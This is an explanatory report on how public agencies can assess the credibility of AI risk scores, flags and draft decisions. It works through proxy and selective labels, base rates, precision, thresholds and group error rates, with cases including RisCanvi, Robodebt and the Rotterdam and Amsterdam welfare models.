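# Assessing the credibility of AI decisions and recommendations in public administration

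## What does it mean for an AI output in government to be credible?

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to rank benefit claims, check applications, monitor public contracts, summarize case files and draft decisions. Many of these systems are statistical models, which use thousands of past cases to find which facts tended to accompany a result, such as an overpayment, and apply the pattern to new cases. Others are language models, which write text. A system's output is whatever it produces for the agency, such as a number, a warning or a written document. Someone must then judge whether to act on it. An output is credible to the extent that evidence justifies relying on it for one stated use.

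AI outputs in government take several forms. A *risk score* estimates how likely something is. For example, a benefit office might rank ten thousand claims by the chance that each contains an error, so that reviewers can start with the riskiest. A *red flag* is a sign of possible corruption that justifies a closer look but proves nothing on its own. A procurement system might flag a road-repair contract because only one firm bid and the tender was open for just five days. An *eligibility finding* states whether a person meets the conditions for something. South Africa introduced automated vetting in 2020 to identify who qualified for its Social Relief of Distress grant, according to legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). A *case summary* condenses a long file, such as the 300 pages a child-welfare officer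 inherits from a colleague. A *draft ruling* proposes a result and gives reasons for it, as in a letter rejecting an appeal against a parking fine that is ready for an officer to sign.

Errors are easier to find in some of these forms than in others. If a summary leaves out a hospital visit, anyone with the file can find the omission. A score that gives a claim a 30% chance of containing an error is harder to fault, because the score is consistent with the claim having an error and with it having none.

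### Deciding, recommending, informing

A system makes a decision if its output takes effect without anyone's approval, for example when an application fails an automated check and a refusal goes out. It makes a recommendation if it proposes a result that an official may accept or reject. It informs a decision if it supplies a score, a fact or a summary and leaves the result open. Public bodies mostly use algorithms to inform human decisions rather than to make final ones, according to *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020), which studies how this use affects public accountability.

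Which of these words an agency uses can matter a great deal. In October 2026 a British MP asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what share of the referrals had proved justified, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic (sex, race, disability and so on). The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. Four weeks later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to identify claims for review in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true, because a review is not a fraud investigation. The model does not determine the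 outcome of a review, but it does help determine who has to undergo one.

Medicines regulation offers a better gauge than the three words. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, asks drug companies to rate a model's influence, meaning how much its output counts beside the other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision. In one example, a model alone picks which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, so influence and consequence are both high. In the other, an image-analysis system checks how full vials are, but the manufacturer also independently measures a sample from every batch, so influence is low even though the consequence of a wrong fill is high. By this measure, a benefit model that "only informs" can have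 high influence if reviewers have no other evidence or no time to look at it.

### Credible for what?

Most of this report's definition of credibility comes from the same guidance, in which the FDA defines it as trust, established by collecting evidence, in a model's performance for a particular *context of use*, meaning the question that the output helps to answer and the part it plays in the answer. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) had already applied this idea to computer models of physical systems, judging predictions against a tolerance that depends on the model's intended use. *Trust in AI* (2022) describes a contract in which a person states what she wants the model to do and then gathers evidence on whether it will do that. A model can be very trustworthy on one contract and not on others. Because people can trust things without evidence, it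 is safer to adjust the FDA's wording and reserve "credibility" for what the evidence supports, whether or not anybody feels trust.

The definition of credibility includes the use because the same output can be credible for one use and not for another. In an invented example, 300 of the 1,000 claims a model ranks highest contain an error, against 50 in 1,000 claims picked at random. The ranking is credible for deciding which claims staff should review first, since each hour of review finds six times as many errors as it would with random selection. It is far from credible as a basis for stopping payments today, because stopping them on all 1,000 claims would cut off 700 households that had done nothing wrong.

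Evidence is also weaker when it comes from a different setting. An agency with many recent cases of its own, and known results for them, can test a system directly on the intended task. Otherwise, it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a vendor's trial in another country, and the value of that evidence depends on how similar the two settings are.

### Accuracy, legality and trust

An AI tool can have high accuracy but very little credibility. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate who will reoffend. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested it on 1,881 releases from 2019, and its predictions were correct for 71.5% of them. But only 29% of that group reoffended, so a rule that predicted "will not reoffend" for everyone would have been correct for 71%. RisCanvi did about as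 well as that rule because it mostly made the same prediction, and it missed 84% of the people who did reoffend.

The 29% is the *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the thing sought is present. The *label* is the recorded result that a system learns from or is tested against. For RisCanvi, the label is whether a person entered prison under a new sentence within five years of release, which is not quite the same as whether they committed a crime.

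An agency also cannot choose between two tools on accuracy alone. An alternative model that an outside audit had recommended was right less often than RisCanvi, 63.6% of the time, but missed only 12% of reoffenders. It also wrongly flagged 47% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 5% for RisCanvi. An agency might accept more false flags in return for fewer missed reoffenders if it wants to offer extra support after release, but it should not if it wants grounds for refusing parole.

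Legality is also a separate matter. South Africa's High Court found the automated grant vetting unconstitutional and invalid. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal will hear the case. Whatever that court rules, a system's legality does not determine how many applicants' incomes it gets right.

Trust in an output is also distinct from its accuracy. In a hypothetical case, a city's system tells two residents that the city has overpaid their housing benefit. Maria's letter is courteous, cites her employer's payroll record and sets out the £640 overpayment month by month. She believes it and pays, but the payroll record belongs to another woman with the same name. Tomas's letter is a single line demanding £210. The amount is exactly right, but he assumes the computer has made a mistake and complains to his councillor.

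*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted when it results from the model's actual trustworthiness and unwarranted otherwise. Maria's trust was unwarranted because it came from the way the letter was written. Trust can be unwarranted even when the model is sound and never fails the person relying on it, if that person trusted it for the wrong reason.

Political scientists use a related term, perceived legitimacy, for the public's sense that a decision, or whoever made it, is legitimate and worthy of acceptance. This acceptance matters because governing by coercion is costly and inefficient. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, argue that agencies can secure perceived legitimacy by justifying their decisions, without disclosing the whole process. They cite the television sketch in which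 an official types in a claimant's details, waits, and announces "Computer says no". Showing the claimant an inscrutable algorithm, they point out, would only make the scene more absurd. But if they are right, an agency could make its decisions more acceptable by explaining them better, without reducing its error rate.

The limited evidence suggests that people respond to how an AI system is used and what safeguards surround it, as well as to its accuracy. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a German experiment by Starke and Lünich in which people saw AI in public administration as less legitimate than human decision-makers, but minded it less when it supported officials than when it replaced them. A study of job seekers, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), varied how often a hiring system made errors and found that the value people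 placed on a right of appeal, an opt-out or a bias audit barely changed. If people valued appeals only as a way to fix mistakes, they should have valued them more when errors were more frequent. This result may not fully carry over from hiring to government, but it is a reason not to treat public comfort with a system as evidence that the system works.

### A reliable system and a right answer

Agencies often present evidence that a system is reliable across many cases as if it showed that the output in a particular case is right. It does not. If an agency has tested its system properly and found it right in 95 cases out of 100, a claimant still cannot learn from the test whether the output in her own case is correct.

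Credibility is hard to assess partly because no data can measure the probability of an event for one person alone. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) uses the example of estimating the chance that a woman named Alice will die within the next twelve months. The natural method is to count the deaths in a group of people like Alice, but she belongs to many groups with different death rates, and the data don't determine which group is the right one to use. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. It also arises for a benefit claimant who is self-employed, a lone parent and a recent arrival in the district, because the error rate among claims differs for each of these groups. Data on a large group can still prove a model wrong if the average it predicts for the group doesn't match what happened.

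A system can also have a good record while barely distinguishing between cases. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a place where it rains exactly every other day and a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening. Over a year, he passes the usual test of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow. Checking only the odd-numbered days would reveal this failure, and checking more finely chosen subsets can reveal subtler ones. But even passing every such check would constrain his forecasts only in the long run, so someone could change the forecasts for any limited number of individuals and the record would still pass.

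Using the Catalan data, Singh and Castillo built 78 scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error gaps between groups, any of which an agency could reasonably have adopted. Two models picked at random gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time, which is more agreement than in the theoretical worst case and more than earlier studies often found on other data. All 78 models agreed for nearly 70% of people. For the remaining 30% or so, two random models agree only about 70% of the time (0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 70% = 91%). These people's predictions depend partly on which model the agency happened to choose, and a report on average performance would not reveal this.

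Singh and Castillo suggest giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, so that the person who would be harmed by a mistake gets the benefit of the doubt. This approach misses 31% of reoffenders, which is more than some alternatives miss but far fewer than RisCanvi does.

How an official can judge the credibility of a single output depends on the kind of output. An eligibility finding concerns a fact that already exists. Someone could have compared the identity number on the payroll record with Maria's, without any statistics about the city's system. A prediction cannot yet be checked against a fact in this way. Dawid discusses Cain, a prisoner up for parole, and concludes that a forecaster whose past forecasts have held up deserves some limited confidence about Cain too, always relative to the information that went into the forecast. The law might restrict that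 information to a few simple characteristics, which makes the forecasts easier to validate but also shallower. Cain could then appeal on the ground that the forecast left out something relevant and specific to him, and he would have to make the case for it. Conversely, one wrong output, however painful, does not show that a system is bad.

### What is particular to government

Someone who needs a disability benefit has only one office to apply to, whereas a shopper who dislikes a store's fraud check can go to another store. To refuse an applicant, the office needs a legal ground and usually has to give reasons, and telling her that "the score was high" provides neither. The exact legal requirements vary by country and by type of decision.

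An AI system also repeats its errors. An official who misreads the rule on seasonal earnings gets only her own files wrong, and her colleagues may read it correctly, but a system that misapplies the rule does so in every file with seasonal earnings. At 400,000 claims a year, a fault that affects 1% of them produces 4,000 wrong outputs, quite possibly all in the same direction.

Busuioc examines what this means for accountability, which she defines, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, as a relationship in which an actor owes an account of its conduct to a forum such as a court, a parliament or an ombudsman. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The process needs information, then explanation, then the possibility of consequences, and AI can obstruct every stage. Models may be too complex to follow, or a vendor may keep them secret.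 Officials then cannot give an *explanation*, an account of why the system produced this output, and people who do not understand a decision cannot effectively contest it. Without their complaints, the agency may keep repeating a fault that it has no other way of noticing.

The agency still has to give reasons for its decisions. Busuioc insists that administrators cannot outsource this duty, and that managers who buy a tool are responsible for buying one that lets their staff fulfil it. For high-stakes decisions she wants models that people can read directly, and she cites research in which models with two or three inputs predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, an American tool that uses 137. The Catalan results partly support her, since a simple scoring system there also did about as well as a complex model. But RisCanvi, itself a fairly simple statistical formula with 43 inputs, still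 missed most reoffenders. People can find faults more easily in a model they can read, but only if they check for them.

Busuioc argues that when officials and algorithms share the work, people should be able to challenge both how the output was produced and how it affected the official's decision. The effect on the decision matters because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. How strong this bias is among public officials is an empirical question, but where it is strong, a system meant only to inform officials will in practice make the decision.

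## What is the output being checked against?

Every accuracy figure compares a system's outputs with labels, so it can be no more reliable than those labels. If an agency reports that its fraud model is right 92% of the time, the model matched the agency's records in 92% of cases. If those records show whom the agency investigated, the figure measures how well the model predicts investigations, which may have little to do with fraud.

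### Stand-ins for the thing itself

There is no record of who mistreats their children or who would commit a crime if released, so developers train the model to predict a *proxy*, something that is recorded. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists the proxies used by eight influential systems. For COMPAS, the American reoffending tool, the proxy is a new arrest within two years or a missed court date. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps an American county decide which families to investigate, uses placement in foster care or repeated referrals within two years. Both depend on what officials and neighbours do as well as on what parents do, so a family that is reported to the hotline more often can score higher without treating its children any worse. Another of the eight, a health programme, used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical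 need, although care for people with poor access to doctors costs little however ill they are.

A proxy label can differ widely from what it is meant to measure. Suppose an agency has a register of 1,000 contractors and investigated 100 of them, of which 40 were corrupt. Another 20 firms were also corrupt, but the agency never investigated them. A model that perfectly predicts which firms were investigated is 100% accurate against that label. If the agency uses it to detect corruption, however, it flags 60 honest firms and misses 20 of the 60 corrupt ones.

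More test data of the same kind would not expose this, because the new cases would be labelled using the same proxy. Someone has to compare the proxy with what it stands for, for example by having experienced investigators work through a few hundred files completely, including files on firms that nobody suspected. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes that agencies raise the problem while they are still deciding whether to build a tool. It takes the idea of validity from the social sciences, roughly whether a measure captures what it is meant to, and turns it into questions for an agency to discuss and document.

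### Officials' own decisions as the label

Agencies often have records only of what officials decided, not of the right answer. Wang and colleagues write that a model trained on those decisions inherits every limitation of human judgement except inconsistency. In their medical example, if specialists overlooked a pattern that indicates disease, the scans would be labelled "healthy", and a model that detected the disease would be scored as wrong.

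Suppose staff at a benefit office relied on an outdated form and wrongly refused 200 of 2,000 claims from carers. A model that matched every decision, including the 200 mistakes, would score 100% for agreement with the office, while a model that applied the law correctly would score 90%. Testing draft rulings by their agreement with officials has the same weakness.

Decisions that a tribunal has corrected make better labels, but they exist only for people who appealed.

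### Cases that nobody examined

Researchers call this last difficulty the *selective labels* problem. A result exists only for cases that an earlier decision let through or picked out. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court can see whether a released defendant reoffends but not whether a detained one would have. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the problem in research on child welfare, policing and financial auditing, among other fields.

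Suppose a benefit agency covers two districts, North and South, with 10,000 claims each. In each district, 500 claims are wrong. The agency's investigators check every claim in North and none in South, so its database shows "no error found" for every South claim. The agency trains a model on this database, and the model treats a South address as a strong sign that a claim is correct.

The numbers are the same the next year, when the agency tests its model. The model flags 1,000 claims, all in North, and 400 of them are wrong. The records show 500 wrong claims, so the model's *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that it flags, appears to be 80%. In fact there are 1,000 wrong claims, and the model has caught 40% of them. Overall accuracy differs much less, at 96.5% against the records and 94% against the truth.

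The agency is pleased with the 80%, so it stops checking every claim in North and checks only the flagged ones. Every wrong claim it finds is then one the model flagged, so measured sensitivity rises to 100% no matter how many wrong claims the model misses.

Analysis of the database alone cannot reveal the mistake, because the records would be identical whether all of South's claims were correct or 500 were wrong. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that selective labels do not determine a model's average error over the whole population unless the analyst adds assumptions. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail too, even when the data contain every relevant fact that officials saw. These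 corrections typically give more weight to examined cases that resemble the neglected ones, but here there are no examined claims from South to weight.

### Checking a random sample of unflagged cases

The agency can fix its test by also investigating a random sample of the claims that the model did not flag. In the example, the model left 19,000 claims unflagged. If investigators check 1,000 of these as thoroughly as they check flagged claims, they can expect to find about 32 wrong ones, or 3.2%. At that rate, the model missed about 600 errors across all 19,000. It caught another 400, so it found about 400 of roughly 1,000 errors, which gives an estimated sensitivity close to the true value of 40%. About 26 of the 32 wrong claims would come from South, so the agency would also learn where the model misses most errors.

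These figures have a margin of error. For 32 errors in 1,000 checks, the usual 95% range is about 2.1% to 4.3%. That means between 400 and 800 missed claims and a sensitivity between a third and a half, which is a rough estimate but enough to rule out a sensitivity of 80%.

At three hours each, the sample's 1,000 checks take 3,000 hours, or about two investigators' work for a year. They find 32 wrong claims, whereas the same number of checks on flagged claims found 400. They also put about 968 people with correct claims through a review, which is a good reason to keep paying claimants until their review ends. A much smaller sample may not answer the question: 100 checks would find about three errors, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 8%. An agency with little money does better to pool several years of checks, or to sample most heavily where it has looked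 least and weight the results to correct for this. Brazil has chosen municipalities for audit by lot, so random selection is at least politically possible.

Random checking corrects for bias in which cases get examined, but the labels can still be wrong, because investigators who misread a rule in flagged cases will misread it in the random sample too.

Some decisions cannot be checked at random. No court will release a random tenth of the prisoners it considers dangerous to see what they do. Analysts can instead estimate the missing results statistically or, as De-Arteaga and colleagues propose, use the cases on which experts consistently agree. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses the problem in neurology, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It uses standard measures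 for patients whose outcome is certain and experts' guesses at what would have happened for the others. This is more honest than testing on the known outcomes alone, but it substitutes judgement for results, so an agency that does the same should report the two groups separately.

### Robodebt

An output can match its label and still have no legal basis. The law determines which facts count, over what period, and what evidence an agency needs before it can demand money. An error rate does not show whether a system meets these requirements. The most damaging example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, whose core calculation was a division and needed no machine learning.

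The scheme began in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's fortnights. The department then calculated a debt from the gap between this average and the income the person had reported while on benefits, as the social policy professor Peter Whiteford explained in ANU Reporter. Averaging assumes stable earnings. Whiteford pointed out on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that this assumption fits badly for people without standard full-time hours, and particularly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

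An invented student, Priya, earns A$26,000 in a tax year by working full-time for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. She studies for the other 13 fortnights, when she receives a benefit and truthfully reports no income. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar above A$200 a fortnight, her calculated debt is 13 × A$400 = A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

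That arithmetic is correct, so a tester who recalculated the averages could have checked thousands of files without finding an error. But Priya's entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight, which an annual total cannot show. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the income rules of the Social Security Act 1991. The two faults are separate. The average would have been accurate for a worker on a steady wage, but the government admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated from averaged tax data.

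According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Anyone who had treated repayment as proof that a person had been overpaid would have counted those 381,000 cases as successes.

In early 2015 the Department of Social Services told the Department of Human Services that the Robodebt plan might need new legislation, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The Royal Commission found that the proposal put to cabinet was misleading and did not disclose that averaging would determine people's entitlements. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averages until November 2019. In 2020 it decided to reduce to zero every debt that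 relied on averaging. The Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal", SBS reported.

She also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the cabinet proposal in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. The Commission referred neither for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence. The Ombudsman's inquiry shows that outside investigators can reach the wrong conclusion about a system when they depend on the agency for information.

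A 2021 settlement provided A$112 million in compensation to robodebt victims, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of the new settlement, with payment due before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The New Daily (2026) put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

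### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services. The government accepted the recommendation and held a consultation that ended in January 2025. In May 2026 the framework was still under development, according to a submission by the Attorney-General's Department (2026).

Narrower rules have come sooner. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for agencies that want new legislation drafted, states that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision itself, and that the law must name a human office-holder who is ultimately responsible for the decision. Agencies must seek legal advice before they automate decisions that call for discretion. From 10 December 2026 they must also publish information about decisions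 that a computer makes wholly or substantially and that affect people's rights or interests. Publication alone is a weak safeguard, though. Robodebt ran for almost three years after it became a public controversy. A private member's bill introduced in September 2026 would also require risk assessments, explanations and a public register of systems, according to the summary by OPAX, a parliamentary tracking site, in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

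Legal errors keep surfacing in the welfare system. The University of Sydney (2025) described a separate set of unlawful debts, worth A$4.31 billion and affecting almost three million people. The department had conceded that the debts were unlawful, and a court largely upheld its method for recalculating them. Brookes (2026) reported in October that some of the harshest automated penalties for welfare recipients were about to resume. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to implement social security policy. The department cited IT changes and better staff training. Advocates replied that it had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions, and that is roughly what a legal test would require it to show.

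### Should predictions about individuals support decisions at all?

Robodebt applied a fixed rule to past data, whereas Wang and colleagues object to what they call *predictive optimization*, which is using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Scores for bail or parole fit the definition. A model used to find errors in existing claims strictly does not, because each claim is already either right or wrong, but it can have many of the same faults.

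They make seven objections, including that systems use bad proxies and that the training data do not match the people the system will assess. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is leaving because she is moving to another city, extra tutoring won't keep her. The decision can also make the predicted outcome more likely, as when setting higher bail for a defendant with a high risk score increases the chance of reoffending. Past decisions distort the data too. One hospital model rated asthma patients as less likely to need readmission because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment.

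The other objections are that social outcomes are hard to predict by any method, that no adjustment fully removes differences in error rates between groups, that a proper system of appeals uses up the promised savings, and that people learn to game the score. At present, critics have to prove harm one system at a time. Wang and colleagues conclude that governments and companies should instead treat such systems as illegitimate until the people who deploy them have answered each objection.

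"Against Predictive Optimization" examines eight systems, chosen for their importance, and finds at least partial support for all seven of its objections in every one. Partial support can include findings about similar systems or the paper's own analysis. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, the support is partial for all seven objections. The paper blames this partly on secretive developers, which is a fair point to some extent. The evidence is too thin to show that every predictive system fails, but it is enough to justify asking an agency for proof before it uses one. The case for asking is stronger in government because the paper sets a higher bar where consequences are severe and people have no choice of provider, as is common there.

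They also suggest replacements, such as a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard or published priority categories. They accept that a lottery may not suit decisions such as bail.

### The same test for officials

Defenders of a flawed model usually reply that the alternative is a flawed official. Wang and colleagues set out much of this case, pointing out that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that written rules are often crude and rarely tested. They cite research by Dressel and Farid in which COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice expertise. This counts against paying for COMPAS, but it hardly shows that unaided judgement is good. Selective labels can hide officials' mistakes too, because a judge who detains too many people never sees which of them would have stayed out of trouble. Wang and colleagues allow that a system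 may be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would leave its faults in place or cause other serious harm.

People make mistakes too, so their decisions should face the same test as the model's, but that does not justify using a model nobody has tested. An agency that makes this argument needs to know how many mistakes people make, measured on the same cases and against the same label as the model.

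In the two-district example, the investigators' old practice of checking every claim in North looked perfect because they found every wrong claim in the records. The random sample revealed more errors in South, so they were actually catching 500 of 1,000 wrong claims, with 10,000 checks. The model catches 400 with 1,000 checks. It is only half as sensitive as the agency believed, but it finds eight times as many errors per check as the old practice. Neither the model nor the old practice finds any of the errors in South.

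## How often is the output wrong, and for whom?

If an agency can defend its labels, it can count two kinds of mistake. A false flag puts a person with a proper claim under suspicion, and a missed case lets a wrongful claim through. The number of each depends on how good the system is and how common wrongful claims are. The second factor is easy to overlook when reading a vendor's test results.

### Why most flags can be wrong

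If a benefit office has 10,000 claims and 2% are wrongful, there are 200 wrongful claims and 9,800 proper ones. A system with a sensitivity of 80% flags 160 of the wrongful claims and misses 40. If its *false positive rate*, the share of proper claims that it flags, is 5%, it also flags 490 proper claims. Staff therefore receive 650 flags, of which 160 are correct. The system's *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 160 ÷ 650, or about 25%. About three in four people it flags have done nothing wrong, even though it flags 80% of wrongful claims and only 5% of proper ones.

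The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

With the office's figures, that is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.049), which again gives about 25%.

Suppose a second office uses the same system, but only 0.5% of its 10,000 claims are wrongful. The system flags 40 of the 50 wrongful claims and about 498 of the 9,950 proper ones, so precision drops to about 7%, even though the system is no worse at telling wrongful claims from proper ones. Its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate is 16, so a flag multiplies the odds of a claim being wrongful by 16 in either office. The odds rise from 1:49 to 16:49 in the first office, but only from 1:199 to 16:199 in the second.

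Catching more wrongful claims would barely improve precision. If the first office's system caught all 200, precision would rise only to 29%, because the 490 false flags would remain. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise precision to 62%. An agency buying a system to find something rare should therefore ask for the false positive rate first, then calculate precision using its own base rate.

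### What a score of 10% should mean

Most systems produce a score and then turn it into a flag. If the scores are calibrated, about 10% of the claims that score 10% are wrongful, and about 30% of those that score 30%. To check this, an analyst sorts test claims into bands by score and compares each band's average score with the share of its claims that investigators found wrongful. If a band of 1,000 claims has an average score of 10% and investigators find that 40 are wrongful, the average score is two and a half times the rate they found.

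A badly calibrated model can still rank claims well. Its scores might all be too high while the riskiest claims are still at the top. This does no harm if staff work down the list until they run out of time, but it does if someone reads a score as a probability. A model can also be well calibrated but useless for ranking, like Dawid's rain forecaster.

One common cause of poor calibration is a training set with the wrong mix of cases. Developers often train a model on past investigations, where perhaps half the cases were wrongful, and then apply it to all claims, where very few are. Unless they correct for the difference, the scores will be much too high.

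### Choosing the threshold

The threshold is the score above which the agency acts. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is wrongful. If the office acts, its expected cost from a mistake is (1 − *p*) × C(false flag). If it doesn't act, the expected cost is *p* × C(missed case). Acting is the cheaper choice when the second figure is larger than the first, and rearranging gives the rule:

act when *p* > C(false flag) ÷ [C(false flag) + C(missed case)]

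Each cost is the extra harm compared with making the right choice for that claim.

Suppose that missing a wrongful claim costs £540, and opening an inquiry into a proper claim costs £60 in staff time and inconvenience to the claimant. An inquiry is then worthwhile if the chance that the claim is wrongful exceeds 60 ÷ (60 + 540), or 10%. Stopping the payment on a proper claim does far more damage, because the claimant may fall behind on rent, borrow at high interest and have to appeal. If that damage comes to £4,860, the threshold for stopping a payment is 4,860 ÷ (4,860 + 540), or 90%. A claim with a 25% chance of being wrongful therefore justifies an inquiry, but the office should not stop the payment.

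These costs are partly value judgements. Even a developer who leaves the threshold at the customary 50% has in effect judged a false flag and a missed case to be equally bad. The rule works only with calibrated scores, and it applies to each claim separately. A batch of flags with an average precision of 25% may include hundreds of claims that each have a 3% chance of being wrongful, which is too low under these costs to justify even an inquiry.

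### Later cases, other places and simpler methods

A model can do well on the cases it learned from by memorizing their quirks, so developers hold some cases back for testing. If they choose these at random from the same years, the test is still fairly easy, because the held-back cases share the same rules, application forms and economy as the rest. It is better to train the model on cases up to a certain date and test it on later ones, since the agency will use it on future cases. The agency can also first run the system on live claims without using its scores.

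A system also needs a new test when it is moved to another place. As in the two offices above, precision can fall from 25% to 7% even if the sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same. Those rates may well change too, because another city may record income differently or have more seasonal workers.

How useful the system looks depends on what it is compared with. In the first office, it finds 160 wrongful claims in 650 checks, about twelve times the 13 or so that random checks would find. If a simple rule, such as checking the claims with the largest gap between declared income and payroll records, found 130 with the same number of checks, the system's advantage over the rule would be 30 cases. That may not cover the system's cost, and a claimant can understand the rule. A fair comparison with officials would also give them the same claims and have them flag the same number, without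 showing them the system's scores.

Simple rules need testing for unequal treatment too. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a simple rule-based risk profile that the Dutch student grants agency used between 2012 and 2023. The profile contributed to indirect discrimination in the agency's checks on students.

### Error rates for different groups

An average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose half of the first office's 10,000 claimants are self-employed and half are employees, and 3% of the self-employed claims are wrongful but only 1% of the employee claims. The system has the same 80% sensitivity and 5% false positive rate for both groups. Among the self-employed it flags 120 wrongful claims and about 242 proper ones, a precision of 33%. Among employees it flags 40 wrongful claims and about 248 proper ones, a precision of 14%. An honest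 claimant has the same chance of being flagged in either group, but 86% of the flags on employees are false, compared with 67% of those on the self-employed.

The office could try to raise the system's precision for employees to 33%. Even if the system still caught 40 of their wrongful claims, it could flag only about 81 of their proper ones, a false positive rate of 1.6%. Honest self-employed claimants would then be three times as likely as honest employees to be wrongly flagged.

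The system can have both equal precision and equal false positive rates only if it deliberately misses most of the wrongful claims by the self-employed. With the false positive rate at 5% for both groups, it would need to catch about 122 wrongful claims among employees to raise their precision to 33%, but they made only 50. Lowering precision for the self-employed to 14% would mean catching only about 39 of their 150 wrongful claims. When base rates differ, an agency usually has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

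### Rotterdam's model

Between 2017 and 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam gave welfare recipients a risk score and investigated those with the highest scores, according to *rotterdam risk score*. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organization, spent two years obtaining the training data, the model file and the code. The scores drew on people's mental health history, relationships and languages. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, a later overview by Lighthouse Reports, states that the model ranked people partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds.

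Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. A public body that doesn't measure errors by group can't know whether its model is wrong more often for some groups than for others. Rotterdam's interest in the model continued after 2021. In written questions that the Municipality of Rotterdam (2023) answered that September, a councillor cited a newspaper report that the Dutch data protection authority had criticized the city's work on a new version.

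### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam began designing its Smart Check system in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over childcare benefits. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, with the help of an algorithm, and resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam wanted a system that was fair and open to inspection. The city gave journalists the code and documents, and ran the journalists' tests on its own data when privacy law prevented it from sharing that data. The fullest accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which analyses the figures, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story written with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

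Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find problems more often. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

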